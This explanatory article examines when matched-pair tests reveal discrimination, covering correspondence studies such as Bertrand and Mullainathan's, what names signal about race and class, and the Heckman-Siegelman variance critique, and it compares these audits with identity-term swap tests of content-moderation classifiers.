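# Matched-pair validity in discrimination audits and in identity-term swap tests of content moderation

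## What are paired discrimination tests and identity-term swap tests?

A paired test, or audit study, is a field experiment for detecting discrimination. Two testers who match in everything that ought to matter but differ in race, sex or another group trait approach the same employer or landlord in person, and the researcher compares their outcomes. A correspondence study does this on paper or online with fictitious applicants, whose group the researcher usually signals through a name. An identity-term swap test applies the same design to software that screens online text for abuse. The auditor takes a sentence that mentions a social group, replaces the word for that group (the identity term) with the word for another, such as "gay" with "straight" or "women" with "Muslims", and compares the software's outputs for the two versions.

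### Paired tests and correspondence studies

In *Audit Studies*, the sociologist Gaddis (2018) dates the method to the 1960s and links its rise to that decade's civil rights laws. Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers and landlords could discriminate openly, and some job advertisements stated a racial preference. After the Act outlawed this, those who still discriminated had reason to hide it. Surveys are a poor way to detect such discrimination because people tend to give the acceptable answer, whereas a test records how they behave. Researchers have since extended the method from race and sex to age, disability, criminal records, religion and sexual orientation, and from jobs and housing to doctors' appointments and replies from politicians.

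Economists also wanted such tests because survey data could not reliably isolate discrimination. They had regressed wages or employment on schooling, experience and other proxies for productivity, and interpreted the remaining racial gap as discrimination. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains that these proxies may miss real differences in productivity between the groups, so the unexplained gap could reflect discrimination, missing data or both. Employers learn things about candidates that no labour force survey records. Tests avoid this problem by creating an artificial pool of applicants designed to have no average differences between groups.

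The *Enforcement Guidance* (1996) of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes how a paired hiring test works. The researcher matches two testers on employment history, education, references and other relevant factors, and both apply for the same job. The researcher then compares their treatment at every stage, including what the employer told each tester about the vacancy, how long the interviews lasted and how far each tester got. If the employer tells a Black tester that the job has gone, a follow-up call can establish whether it is still open. According to the guidance, "If the testers are properly matched, unequal treatment of them will evidence discrimination."

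American institutions accept evidence of this kind. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a tester who had received false information about available housing could sue. In its guidance, the EEOC extends the same right to job testers and the organisations that send them, despite a 1994 appeals court ruling that denied individual testers an injunction unless they could show likely future harm. The EEOC still lists the guidance among its current documents. The federal government also funds some housing tests. In August 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) reported that a court had set aside a government plan that would have cut off this funding.

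The Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran the best-known in-person hiring tests in the United States. *Using Testers to Fill an Enforcement Void* (1993) reports that one study compared Black and white applicants and a parallel one measured discrimination against Hispanic applicants in Chicago and San Diego. Such studies are expensive, and a researcher who can afford only a few pairs of testers depends heavily on each pair being well matched. The testers also know what the study is for, which may affect how they behave.

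Fictitious applicants avoid both problems. For the most famous correspondence study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers between July 2001 and May 2002. They took real résumés from job search websites, removed the owners' names and contact details, and moved the Boston résumés to Chicago and vice versa by substituting local schools and employers. They sorted the résumés into higher- and lower-quality pools. They sent most employers two résumés from each pool, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair an African-American-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name.

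The names came from Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked those most distinctive of one race, then asked 30 people per name, in public places in Chicago, what race they thought a person with that name would be. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American in the birth records but which many people do not associate with African-Americans. The remaining names included Emily Walsh and Greg Baker for white applicants and Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones for African-American applicants. Each résumé listed a phone number that led to a voice mailbox, and the outcome was whether the employer called or e-mailed to offer an interview.

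Résumés with white names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The gap was only 3.20 percentage points, but it meant that white names drew about 50 percent more callbacks, roughly the same benefit as eight more years of work experience. The ratio was almost identical in the two cities. The gap was wider among higher-quality résumés (4.1 points) than among lower-quality ones (2.3 points), because a better résumé helped white applicants more.

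About 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Employers favoured the white applicants in 8.4 percent of cases and the African-American applicants in 3.5 percent, so a single test in which the white applicant does better could easily be chance. The evidence of discrimination is the imbalance over many tests, which is also why the EEOC's guidance suggests sending several sets of testers to the same employer.

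Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that a callback is not a job offer and that newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work. They also assigned names rather than race itself. Some employers may not have noticed the names, which might suggest social class as well as race. The researchers tested the class explanation against data on the education of mothers who chose each name and found little support for it.

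### Classifiers and swap tests

A hate speech or toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a label, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", or a score, commonly between 0 and 1. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the task as estimating the probability that content *C* violates policy *P*. If the output is a score, the operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. Whether to remove flagged text or have a moderator review it is a separate decision.

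Such a system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless text that it flags. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, recall that a widely used classifier scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in early tests. A false negative is hateful text that it lets through. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, give the example of a current model that did not label "Women are just so sickening." as hateful. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments, and raising it does the reverse.

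The classifier that scored "I am a gay man" as toxic was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It launched in 2017 and became the standard tool in the field. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day for researchers and for publishers, including *The New York Times*. It measured toxicity, which Jigsaw defined as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. Many studies used the toxicity score as a proxy for hate speech, which is a narrower category covering attacks on people for a protected characteristic such as religion or race. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the score corresponded neither to the severity of a comment nor to the share of annotators who would object to it, and that users often set the threshold study by study without recording why.

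Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API after December 31, 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) see the closure as part of a broader move by platforms towards large language models that receive the moderation policy as written instructions.

To build a trained classifier, developers collect thousands of texts that people have given one of two labels under some policy. The training procedure finds patterns that separate the two labels, but the classifier never receives the policy itself. If the word "gay" appears mostly in comments that annotators marked as toxic, the classifier can come to treat the word as a sign of toxicity in any context. A policy-reading model instead takes in the written rules together with the text, and can return an explanation along with its label.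 OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one such model, whose policy developers can rewrite without retraining it.

Trained classifiers are still in use. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its policy-reading model, which is also slower and more expensive to run. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe using large models for sarcasm and other difficult cases after smaller, faster models have handled most of the content. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, find that platforms do not yet widely rely on language models alone for moderation. An auditor may therefore be testing either kind of system, or a chain of both.

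The swap test applies to all of them, since it needs only the input and the output. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), which tested a toxicity classifier on two sentences. The classifier rated "Some people are gay" as 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2 percent likely. Both sentences are true and inoffensive, but almost any threshold an operator might choose would flag only the first. The field has since moved on from that kind of small neural network, but it still uses the test. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran four current language models on 421 templates, sentences with a slot for the identity term. They filled each slot in turn with a term for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

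### The shared inference

Both methods rest on the same argument: the inputs were alike except for the group, the outputs differed, and so the decision-maker is biased. This argument assumes both that the name or identity term caused the difference and that the difference amounts to bias. Bertrand and Mullainathan establish the cause by assigning names at random, so that over thousands of résumés the two groups have the same qualifications on average. A swap test hardly needs randomisation, because the auditor can submit the same sentence twice with one term changed, whereas an employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would become suspicious.

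The claim about meaning is harder to establish, because an employer may infer more than race from a name, and swapping an identity term may change what a sentence means. Garg and colleagues therefore call a changed score only "an indicator of a potential problem".

The table sets the parts of the two methods side by side.

| Discrimination test | Swap test | How the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Employer or landlord | Classifier | A correspondence study samples many employers; a swap test puts many sentences to one classifier |
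| Résumé | Template | An employer receives different résumés under different names; a classifier receives the same words each time |
| Name | Identity term | A name hints at who is applying; an identity term states whom the sentence is about |
| Employer's standard for an interview | Threshold | The researcher cannot observe the employer's standard; the auditor can often see the score and set the threshold |
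| Callback | Flag | A callback benefits the applicant; a flag can protect a group from abuse or suppress harmless speech about it |
| Gap in callback rates | Gap in scores, flags or errors | Equal callback rates are the benchmark for equally qualified applicants; equal scores are the benchmark only if the two sentences deserve the same label |

How much a swap test can prove about a classifier depends on whether these correspondences hold, and each of them has to be tested.

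## What must be true for a matched pair to reveal discrimination?

A matched pair reveals discrimination only if the two applicants are equal, on average, in everything that affects the decision apart from their group. The researcher can ensure this for the details on a résumé but must assume it for everything else. Neumark states the condition in a few lines of algebra and shows what a test measures when it fails.

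### The basic result

The starting point is productivity, P, which is what an applicant is worth to a given firm:

P = βXᴵ + Xᴵᴵ + F

Xᴵ stands for the characteristics that the researcher controls, such as schooling and work experience, and β converts them into units of productivity. Xᴵᴵ stands for the unobservables, which are all the other characteristics that matter for the job, such as punctuality or skill with customers. The researcher neither controls nor records them. F stands for whatever makes all workers at that firm more or less productive.

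The employer then treats the applicant in some way, T, which is easiest to think of as a wage offer:

T = P + γR

R is 1 for a minority applicant and 0 for a white one, so γ (gamma) affects only minority applicants. If γ is −$1, the employer offers Black applicants a dollar an hour less than equally productive white applicants. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker, who modelled prejudiced employers as if they deducted a penalty from the wages of the group they disliked.

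Suppose a Black tester and a white tester apply to the same firm. F is the same for both, and the researcher has set Xᴵ at the same level for both. Subtracting the white tester's offer from the Black tester's removes these two terms and leaves:

T(Black) − T(white) = γ + E(Xᴵᴵ, Black) − E(Xᴵᴵ, white)

E(Xᴵᴵ) is the average value of the uncontrolled part in each group, as the employer judges it. The test measures γ plus any difference between the two groups' averages, so it measures γ alone only if the averages are equal.

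Suppose the controlled characteristics are worth $14 an hour, the firm's own contribution is $2, and the white tester's uncontrolled part is $4. The white tester gets an offer of $20. The Black tester's offer depends on both γ and the uncontrolled part.

| Case | γ | Black tester's uncontrolled part | Black tester's offer | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testers are equal in every other way | −$1 | $4 | $19 | −$1 |
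| The employer assumes that Black applicants are less productive | −$1 | $3 | $18 | −$2 |
| The employer applies no penalty, but the Black tester interviews less well | $0 | $3 | $19 | −$1 |
| The employer applies a penalty, but the Black tester interviews better | −$1 | $5 | $20 | $0 |

A researcher who saw only the final column could not tell the first employer, who discriminates, from the third, who does not. The researcher would also wrongly conclude that the fourth does not discriminate. More tests would not help, because averaging over thousands of pairs removes chance differences between individual applicants but not differences between the group averages.

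The algebra also assumes that β is the same for both groups, so a year of experience counts as much on a Black applicant's résumé as on a white applicant's. If it counted for less, the measured gap would depend on how much experience the researcher put on the résumés. Most tests record a yes-or-no decision, the callback, so it is not enough for the unobservables to have equal averages in both groups. A gap can also arise when they vary more in one group than in the other.

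An average gap of zero across employers can hide discrimination in both directions. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. On average, the companies contacted men and women equally often. But the gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, because some favoured men and others women. The racial gap was more consistent in direction, with distinctively Black names reducing the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average.

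### Differences between testers

An employer who interviews someone learns a great deal that the researcher never recorded. Neumark and Rich (2019) explain in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* that researchers therefore often train in-person testers to act, speak and dress alike, and that some testers are actors. Training can reduce differences in warmth, confidence or accent but is unlikely to remove them.

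Even small differences of this kind can matter. Neumark cites a 1993 critique by Heckman and Siegelman, who showed that traits only weakly related to productivity can cause large biases because the researcher has equalised the others. An employer who would normally choose the more experienced candidate finds that both have the same experience, and may choose the one with the firmer handshake instead. If the white tester has the firmer handshake, he has it at every firm the pair visits, so the study records a consistent racial gap.

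The training may itself create differences between testers. In the Urban Institute's hiring studies, trainers told both white and minority testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". Heckman and Siegelman objected that testers might then subconsciously behave in ways that led to the expected result. For example, a Black tester who expects to be turned down might seem guarded, and the employer might react to that. This would be an experimenter effect, in which the researcher's expectations influence the outcome. It is only a suspicion about these studies, but it is hard to dismiss afterwards because the outcome of a test doesn't show whether the employer reacted to the tester's race or behaviour.

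Correspondence studies avoid both problems, since a fictitious applicant has no handshake and no expectations.

### What employers assume about applicants

Applicants in a correspondence study are fictitious, so the uncontrolled part of productivity, such as punctuality or skill with customers, is only what the employer imagines it to be. An employer who believes that Black applicants have, on average, attended worse schools may expect less of a Black applicant whose résumé is otherwise identical. Economists call this statistical discrimination and distinguish it from taste discrimination, which is the penalty γ. In the second row of the table, each accounts for one dollar of the two-dollar gap.

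A correspondence study measures the sum of taste-based and statistical discrimination. Neumark argues that this sum is still worth knowing because American law forbids both. Kline and colleagues quote the EEOC's guidelines, under which an employer "may not base hiring decisions on stereotypes and assumptions about a person's race". An employer who rejects Black applicants because of a belief about their average productivity has treated them differently because of their race, even if the belief is statistically accurate and the employer bears them no ill will. Kline and colleagues therefore set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated". They are more cautious about how a court would treat the result, since it is unclear whether statistics from a correspondence study would be enough to win a case on their own.

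This legal argument does not solve the problem for in-person tests. If a Black tester really does interview less well, an employer who prefers the white tester may be responding to the interview without assuming anything about race. The same term in the equation is therefore part of the discrimination when it comes from the employer's assumptions, but an error when it comes from a real difference between the testers.

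The mixture remains a problem for an economist who wants to know why employers discriminate. Neumark concedes that correspondence studies are not necessarily better than in-person tests at isolating taste discrimination. Fuller résumés help because they leave the employer less to guess. But identical résumés do not always convey the same information about both applicants. In studies of age discrimination, for example, if researchers give a 60-year-old the same ten years of experience as a 35-year-old, the employer may wonder what the older applicant did in the other decades.

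### What a name tells an employer

The legal argument relies on the employer inferring the applicant's race from the name and then making assumptions based on race. But an employer might also draw conclusions from the name directly. For example, an employer might think that "DaShawn" suggests a poor family but "Malcolm" does not, although researchers treat both names as Black. If so, part of the measured gap is a response to social class. The Civil Rights Act forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not by class.

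*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives a general account of this problem. Its main example is a survey that asks Americans whether they would support an attack on a country developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country is a democracy and others that it is not. The survey is meant to measure the effect of democracy alone, but respondents who read "a democracy" are also more likely to picture a country in Europe. Any difference between the two groups' answers may therefore reflect the imagined location.

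Information equivalence is the condition that rules this out. Let Z be the wording that a person receives and B that person's beliefs about background features that the researcher wants to hold constant. The condition is that, for every person,

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Changing the wording can change what people believe about the attribute of interest, but it must not change their other relevant beliefs. In a correspondence study, Z is the name, the attribute of interest is race, and B includes beliefs about class, education and citizenship. Random assignment ensures that employers who receive a Black name are similar to those who receive a white name, but it does not control what either group infers from the name, so it does not guarantee that the condition holds.

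Dafoe and colleagues expect the condition to fail often. They propose that people update their beliefs roughly in line with real-world correlations, so a survey experiment has the same confounders as an observational study of the same question. Their experiments support this. If they are right, Americans will associate Black names with lower incomes, because Black Americans do have lower incomes on average.

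### Evidence on names

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, tested these predictions by asking whether people recognise the race that a name is supposed to signal. He chose 200 first names using New York birth records from 1994 to 2012, and classed 80 as Black, 80 as white and 40 as Hispanic. Between September 2014 and August 2015, 7,881 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each of 20 names.

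Respondents identified Black names as Black much more often when the mothers who chose those names had less education. They did so 91.8 percent of the time for names in the lowest quarter for mothers' education, compared with 59.5 percent for names in the highest quarter. A researcher might not anticipate this, because names that look equally good as signals of race can differ widely in mothers' education. In the birth records, about 92 percent of the children named DaQuan and of those named Jabari have Black mothers, but only 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari.

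Surnames also affected how respondents read first names. They read the Black first names as Black 75.0 percent of the time with no surname, 82.5 percent with a typically Black surname and 66.5 percent with a typically white one. A weak signal makes discrimination look smaller than it is. If 60 percent of employers recognise a name as Black and the rest treat the applicant as white, a true gap of 5 percentage points will appear as 3. Gaddis suspects that something like this may explain why three studies of for-profit college degrees disagreed, even though they ran at about the same time and in many of the same cities. The one that found no racial discrimination had signalled race by combining generic or white first names with Black surnames, but the studies differed in other ways too.

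His results show that the names that signal race most clearly are also those that less educated mothers tend to choose, so researchers who choose clearer signals of race are likely to signal class more strongly too. Distinctive names of any kind are also unusual. Only 18.9 percent of the Black children in the New York records had a first name more common among the children of Black mothers than of white mothers.

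*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) measured the class signal directly. Across five surveys, 11,530 respondents gave 151,899 judgements of 1,000 combinations of first and last names. They rated people with white and Asian names highest in education and income, followed by people with Black names and then people with Hispanic names. In three of the surveys, respondents had to state the person's race before judging education and income, which may have influenced their answers. But a fourth survey, which asked only about class, found a similar pattern.

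These surveys show what people say about a name when a researcher asks them to think about it, but an employer sorting through résumés gets no such request. Crabtree and colleagues make this point themselves and cite earlier work by Butler and Homola and by Carnes and Holbein suggesting that the class signals in names do not influence people's behaviour. Researchers have to compare the perceptions with decisions to find out whether these signals have an effect.

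For *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, Landgrave and Weller (2021) e-mailed 4,460 American state legislators in October 2018, posing as college students who wanted help registering to vote. They used twelve male names, four white, four Black and four Hispanic. In a separate survey, 446 people rated the names, with about 65 ratings for each. Raters formed quite different impressions of names from the same group. Among the Black names, 45 percent of raters thought Jamal Gaines was working class, compared with 22 percent for Kobe Jefferson. The figure for Ethan Miller, a white name, was 12 percent. Raters were also less likely to think the men with Hispanic names were natural-born citizens. Between 52 and 65 percent thought so, depending on the name, compared with 78 to 90 percent for the white names.

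When the share of raters who saw a name as low-status was 10 percentage points higher, legislators' reply rate was about 2.9 points lower. Landgrave and Weller then entered perceived race, class, sex and migrant status into one regression. Low status was still associated with fewer replies, as was a Hispanic name, but a Black name made no detectable difference. They conclude that researchers cannot attribute the gaps in such experiments to minority status alone.

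Their evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of e-mails, because the perceptions vary only between names and the regression has to separate five overlapping traits with just twelve names. The raters were also members of the public, because the legislators would not answer explicit questions about race.

Employers do not seem to react to the class associations of particular names. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) examined the contact rate for each first name in their earlier large hiring experiment, which used 19 names for each combination of race and sex. If employers were reacting to class associations, some Black names should have done much better than others. Instead, the contact rates clustered around two values, one for the Black names and one for the white names. When Kline and colleagues sorted the names into grades by contact rate,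 the grades strongly predicted a name's race but not its sex.

This fits Bertrand and Mullainathan's earlier conclusion that employers inferred little about class from the names. Employers may still assume that all Black applicants come from poorer families, whatever their first names, which would lower the contact rate for every Black name by a similar amount. That assumption is based on race, so it counts as statistical discrimination. The hiring evidence therefore mostly supports reading the gap as racial discrimination in the legal sense. The legislators had much less information than an employer with a full résumé, which may be why the impression a name made mattered more to them.

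### Making the signal cleaner

Using several names for each group protects a study against the peculiarities of any one name. Using only Jamal Gaines for Black applicants would exaggerate the class difference, while using only Kobe Jefferson would understate it. More names also let researchers check whether results differ within a group, as Kline and colleagues did. But averaging over names cannot remove an association all the names share.

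Researchers can address shared associations by testing what people infer from the names before the experiment begins. Such pre-testing used to be rare. Gaddis found 89 correspondence studies since 1970 that signalled race through names. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names, and more than a third had reused Bertrand and Mullainathan's names or another published list. Researchers can now consult large databases. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and of 26 other characteristics for 336 of them.

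Researchers can use such ratings to choose Black and white names that suggest the same class, or to limit a particular confounder. Landgrave and Weller gave their Hispanic senders English first names because Spanish ones might suggest a non-citizen, who could not vote. Raters were indeed about 19 percentage points more likely to take "Jose" for a non-citizen than "Joe" with the same surname. But matching on class pushes researchers towards Black names that educated mothers choose, which fewer people recognise as Black.

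Researchers can also state the applicant's class or education, so that nobody has to infer it from the name. Employment studies routinely do this because résumés list schools and jobs, but many studies of landlords and public officials do not. Dafoe and colleagues found that stating a background detail equalises beliefs about that detail and others closely correlated with it, but leaves the rest unequal. Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract had no useful effect.

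Even stating a person's education may not fully remove differences in the social class that people infer from names. In their fifth survey, Crabtree and colleagues told 1,858 respondents that a named person had a high school diploma, a state university degree or an Ivy League degree. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names and the same qualification. The Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

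In studies that use e-mail, the order in which recipients see information causes a further difficulty. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry in Exposure* points out that recipients see the sender's name before they decide whether to open a message, and see any other information only if they open it. A landlord who deletes an e-mail from Jamal unread never learns that Jamal is a lawyer. Details inside the message then appear to have less influence than the name because fewer recipients have seen them.

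Some researchers would want to keep the class signal, and Crabtree and colleagues consider both keeping and removing it defensible. If employers treat Black applicants worse partly because they assume these applicants are poor, that assumption is part of how racial discrimination works, and a study that holds perceived class constant leaves out part of what it set out to measure. A researcher who wants the effect of race apart from class should choose names that suggest the same class, but must then assume that perceived race does not itself affect perceived class. Otherwise, holding class constant also removes some of the effect of race. Critics of the whole approach doubt that race can be separated from its correlates at all. Crabtree and colleagues do not recommend giving up names, since alternatives such as photographs and voice recordings may convey even more unintended information.

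## Why can equal averages still mislead a paired test?

Even if a study uses ideal names, and employers expect the same of Black and white applicants on average, callback rates can differ when nobody has penalised either group. This happens if the qualities the researcher does not control vary more in one group than the other. Heckman and Siegelman made this argument in their 1993 critique of the Urban Institute's tests, and economists now call it the Heckman-Siegelman critique. Neumark considers it perhaps the most damaging objection to paired tests, because it applies to fictitious applicants as well as to in-person testers.

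Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, applied the argument to in-person hiring tests in three cities. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 19.1 percent of 241 tests, and only the Black tester did in 5.8 percent. The figures were 9.6 and 4.5 percent in Chicago, and 4.8 and 8.3 percent in Denver, where the Black testers did better. Heckman thought that only "a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in these results. He argued that even these gaps might come from how well qualified the researchers had made their testers look.

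### The hiring threshold

The earlier equation described a wage offer, which rises and falls with productivity dollar for dollar, so only the group averages matter. For a callback, the employer instead has to judge whether the applicant is good enough. In the model, an applicant gets a callback if

βX* + Xᴵᴵ + γR > c

Here c is the employer's threshold, and X* is the standardisation level, at which the researcher fixes every applicant's controlled characteristics. As before, Xᴵᴵ is the uncontrolled part of productivity and γR is the penalty for Black applicants, if there is one. The firm's own contribution, F, has the same distribution for both groups, so Neumark includes it in Xᴵᴵ.

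Suppose that Xᴵᴵ follows a bell curve with an average of zero in both groups, but that its standard deviation is σ_B among Black applicants and σ_W among white applicants. The probabilities of a callback are then

Black applicants: Φ[(βX* + γ − c)/σ_B]

White applicants: Φ[(βX* − c)/σ_W]

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It converts a distance from the threshold, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. An applicant whose résumé is exactly at the threshold has a 50 percent chance of a callback. The chance is 84.1 percent at one standard deviation above the threshold and 15.9 percent at one below.

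If the employer applies no penalty, γ is zero and the two numerators are equal. The probabilities still differ if σ_B and σ_W are different, except when the résumés are exactly at the threshold. Heckman plotted a case with variances of 2.25 and 1, or standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. The table gives white applicants the larger standard deviation, as Neumark does in his simulations, and its last column adds a penalty of half a unit.

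| Résumé quality relative to the threshold (βX* − c) | White callbacks | Black callbacks, no penalty | Black callbacks, penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25.2% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| +1 | 74.8% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| +1.5 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 84.1% |
| +2 | 90.9% | 97.7% | 93.3% |

An employer who applies no penalty calls back 25.2 percent of white applicants and 15.9 percent of Black applicants when their résumés are one unit below the threshold. A researcher would report substantial discrimination. When the résumés are one unit above the threshold, the rates are 74.8 and 84.1 percent, and the same employer appears to favour Black applicants.

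Greater variation in a group's unobserved qualities helps its applicants with weak résumés and harms those with strong ones. An applicant with a weak résumé passes the threshold only if their unobserved qualities are unusually good, which is more common in the group that varies more. An applicant with a strong résumé fails only if those qualities are unusually bad, which is also more common in that group.

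Unequal variation can also hide discrimination. The employer in the last column penalises Black applicants, yet at 1.5 units above the threshold both groups have a callback rate of 84.1 percent. At two units above it, Black applicants have the higher rate. Heckman concluded that paired tests can show discrimination where there is none and can also miss real discrimination.

To work out the direction of the error, a researcher needs to know which group varies more and whether the résumés are above or below the threshold. Early economic models of statistical discrimination suggested that the unobservables vary more among Black workers, but Neumark notes that the evidence is unclear. *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique* (Neumark, Burn and Button, 2016) gives a more specific reason to expect a difference by age: people invest in their skills to different degrees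 throughout their careers, so older workers may vary more than younger ones.

According to Heckman, studies rarely report their standardisation level. Setting it low produces weak résumés that draw few callbacks, which makes differences hard to detect, but setting it very high may make applicants look overqualified and put employers off.

The model fits in-person tests more naturally than correspondence studies. An employer who interviews a tester sees some of Xᴵᴵ, but one who has only a résumé sees none of it, so every employer who receives the same pair of résumés should make the same choice. Real employers still differ. Neumark suggests that the missing qualities may be worth more at some firms than at others, or that each employer may guess at them, with a wider range of guesses for the group that employers believe to be more varied.

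### Varying the quality of applicants

If all the résumés are of the same quality, a researcher cannot tell a penalty from unequal variation between groups. Suppose that 25.2 percent of white applicants and 15.9 percent of Black applicants get callbacks. The first row of the table produces these rates with no penalty and standard deviations of 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. A half-unit penalty for Black applicants and a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups would produce the same rates, because (−1 − 0.5)/1.5 and −1/1 both equal −1.

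Neumark's solution is to vary the applicants' quality. Suppose the researcher improves all the résumés by one unit, which brings them to the threshold. The white callback rate rises to 50 percent under both explanations. The Black callback rate also rises to 50 percent if unequal variation caused the original gap, but only to 36.9 percent if a penalty caused it.

The method works because an improvement on paper changes fewer decisions when the unobservables vary widely. A probit model uses the function Φ to estimate how each qualification affects the probability of a callback. It can only measure these effects relative to the spread of the unobservables, so its coefficient on a qualification is β/σ_W for white applicants and β/σ_B for Black applicants. If β is the same for both groups, dividing the first coefficient by the second gives σ_B/σ_W. The researcher can then use this ratio and the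 callback rates to work out γ.

An ordinary probit assumes that the unobservables have the same variance in both groups. Neumark instead uses a heteroskedastic probit, which allows the variances to differ and estimates everything together. It sets σ_W to 1 and σ_B to exp(ω), so ω is zero if the two are equal. It then divides the effect of race on the callback rate into two parts:

Effect through level: φ(s/σ) × γ/σ

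Effect through variance: φ(s/σ) × (−sω)/σ

In these formulas, s is the applicant's average position relative to the threshold, including any penalty, σ is the standard deviation at which the researcher evaluates the effect, and φ is the height of the bell curve. The effect through level is what would happen if race changed only how employers valued an applicant, and the effect through variance is what would happen if it changed only the spread of the unobservables. If applicants are on average below the threshold, s is negative, so greater variation among Black applicants raises their callback rate.

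All this assumes that a qualification is worth the same to employers whichever group the applicant belongs to. That could be false if, for example, white applicants attended better schools, because an extra year of schooling might then add more to their productivity. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving both applicants addresses in the same area. Heckman and Siegelman raised an objection that is harder to deal with. They suggested that employers might discriminate against highly educated Black applicants but not against less educated ones.

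The interpretation of Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that a better résumé helped white applicants more than Black applicants depends heavily on this assumption. One explanation is that employers give Black applicants less credit for their qualifications, which would itself be discrimination. Neumark's explanation is that unobserved characteristics vary more among Black applicants, so a better résumé changes fewer decisions about them.

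Researchers can partly test the assumption if the résumés vary in several ways. If unequal variation is the only reason the coefficients differ, the ratio between the white and Black applicants' coefficients should be the same for every qualification. If academic honours counted half as much for Black applicants but computer skills counted equally, unequal variation alone could not explain the difference. Economists call this a test of overidentifying restrictions, because the data provide several estimates of a ratio when the method needs only one. The test cannot confirm the assumption, because an employer who discounted all of Black applicants' qualifications by the same fraction would also produce a constant ratio.

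Neumark tested the method on simulated data that violated the assumption, making quality count either 1.1 times or twice as much for white applicants as for Black ones. The method still estimated zero on average when there was no penalty, and when there was one, it exaggerated the size but got the direction right. These simulations set the threshold, c, equal to the average of the unobservables, and Neumark acknowledges that the results are less clear otherwise.

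If quality counts *k* times as much for white applicants, the method estimates *k*γ − (*k* − 1)c instead of the true penalty γ, with everything measured in white standard deviations. When c is zero, the estimate is *k* times the true penalty. But when c is 1 and *k* is 1.1, the method estimates a penalty of 0.1 even if there is none.

The correction also assumes that the unobservables are normally distributed. Neumark does not claim that the results would hold under other distributions or hiring rules. For instance, an employer might look for the applicant whose skills best match the job and reject overqualified applicants.

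### What the correction changes

Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, first for men and women together and then for women alone, with and without information about the applicant's neighbourhood. The ordinary probit gave an effect of −3.0 percentage points for a Black name. The heteroskedastic probit gave a slightly smaller overall effect of −2.4 to −2.7 points.

The effect through level was −5.4 to −8.6 points and the effect through variance was +2.8 to +6.2 points. Each was larger than the total effect because they partly offset each other. The estimated standard deviation of the unobservables was 1.15 to 1.37 times as large for Black applicants as for white ones. Fewer than one in ten applications drew a callback, so in the model, the typical résumé falls below the callback threshold. There, the extra variation would help Black applicants and make the penalty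 look smaller.

Neumark concludes that the correction strengthens the evidence of discrimination. The corrected estimate of the penalty is larger but much less precise, with a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary estimate. Only the largest of the four estimates is more than twice its standard error, the usual rough requirement for statistical significance. The ratio of standard deviations did not differ significantly from one in any version, so the data are also compatible with equal variation, which would require no correction.

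The overidentification tests did not reject the assumption of equal coefficients, although one p-value was as low as 0.17. Neumark then dropped the qualifications that seemed to matter more for Black applicants and got similar results. The similar results offer limited reassurance, because dropping those qualifications tends to raise the estimated variation among Black applicants.

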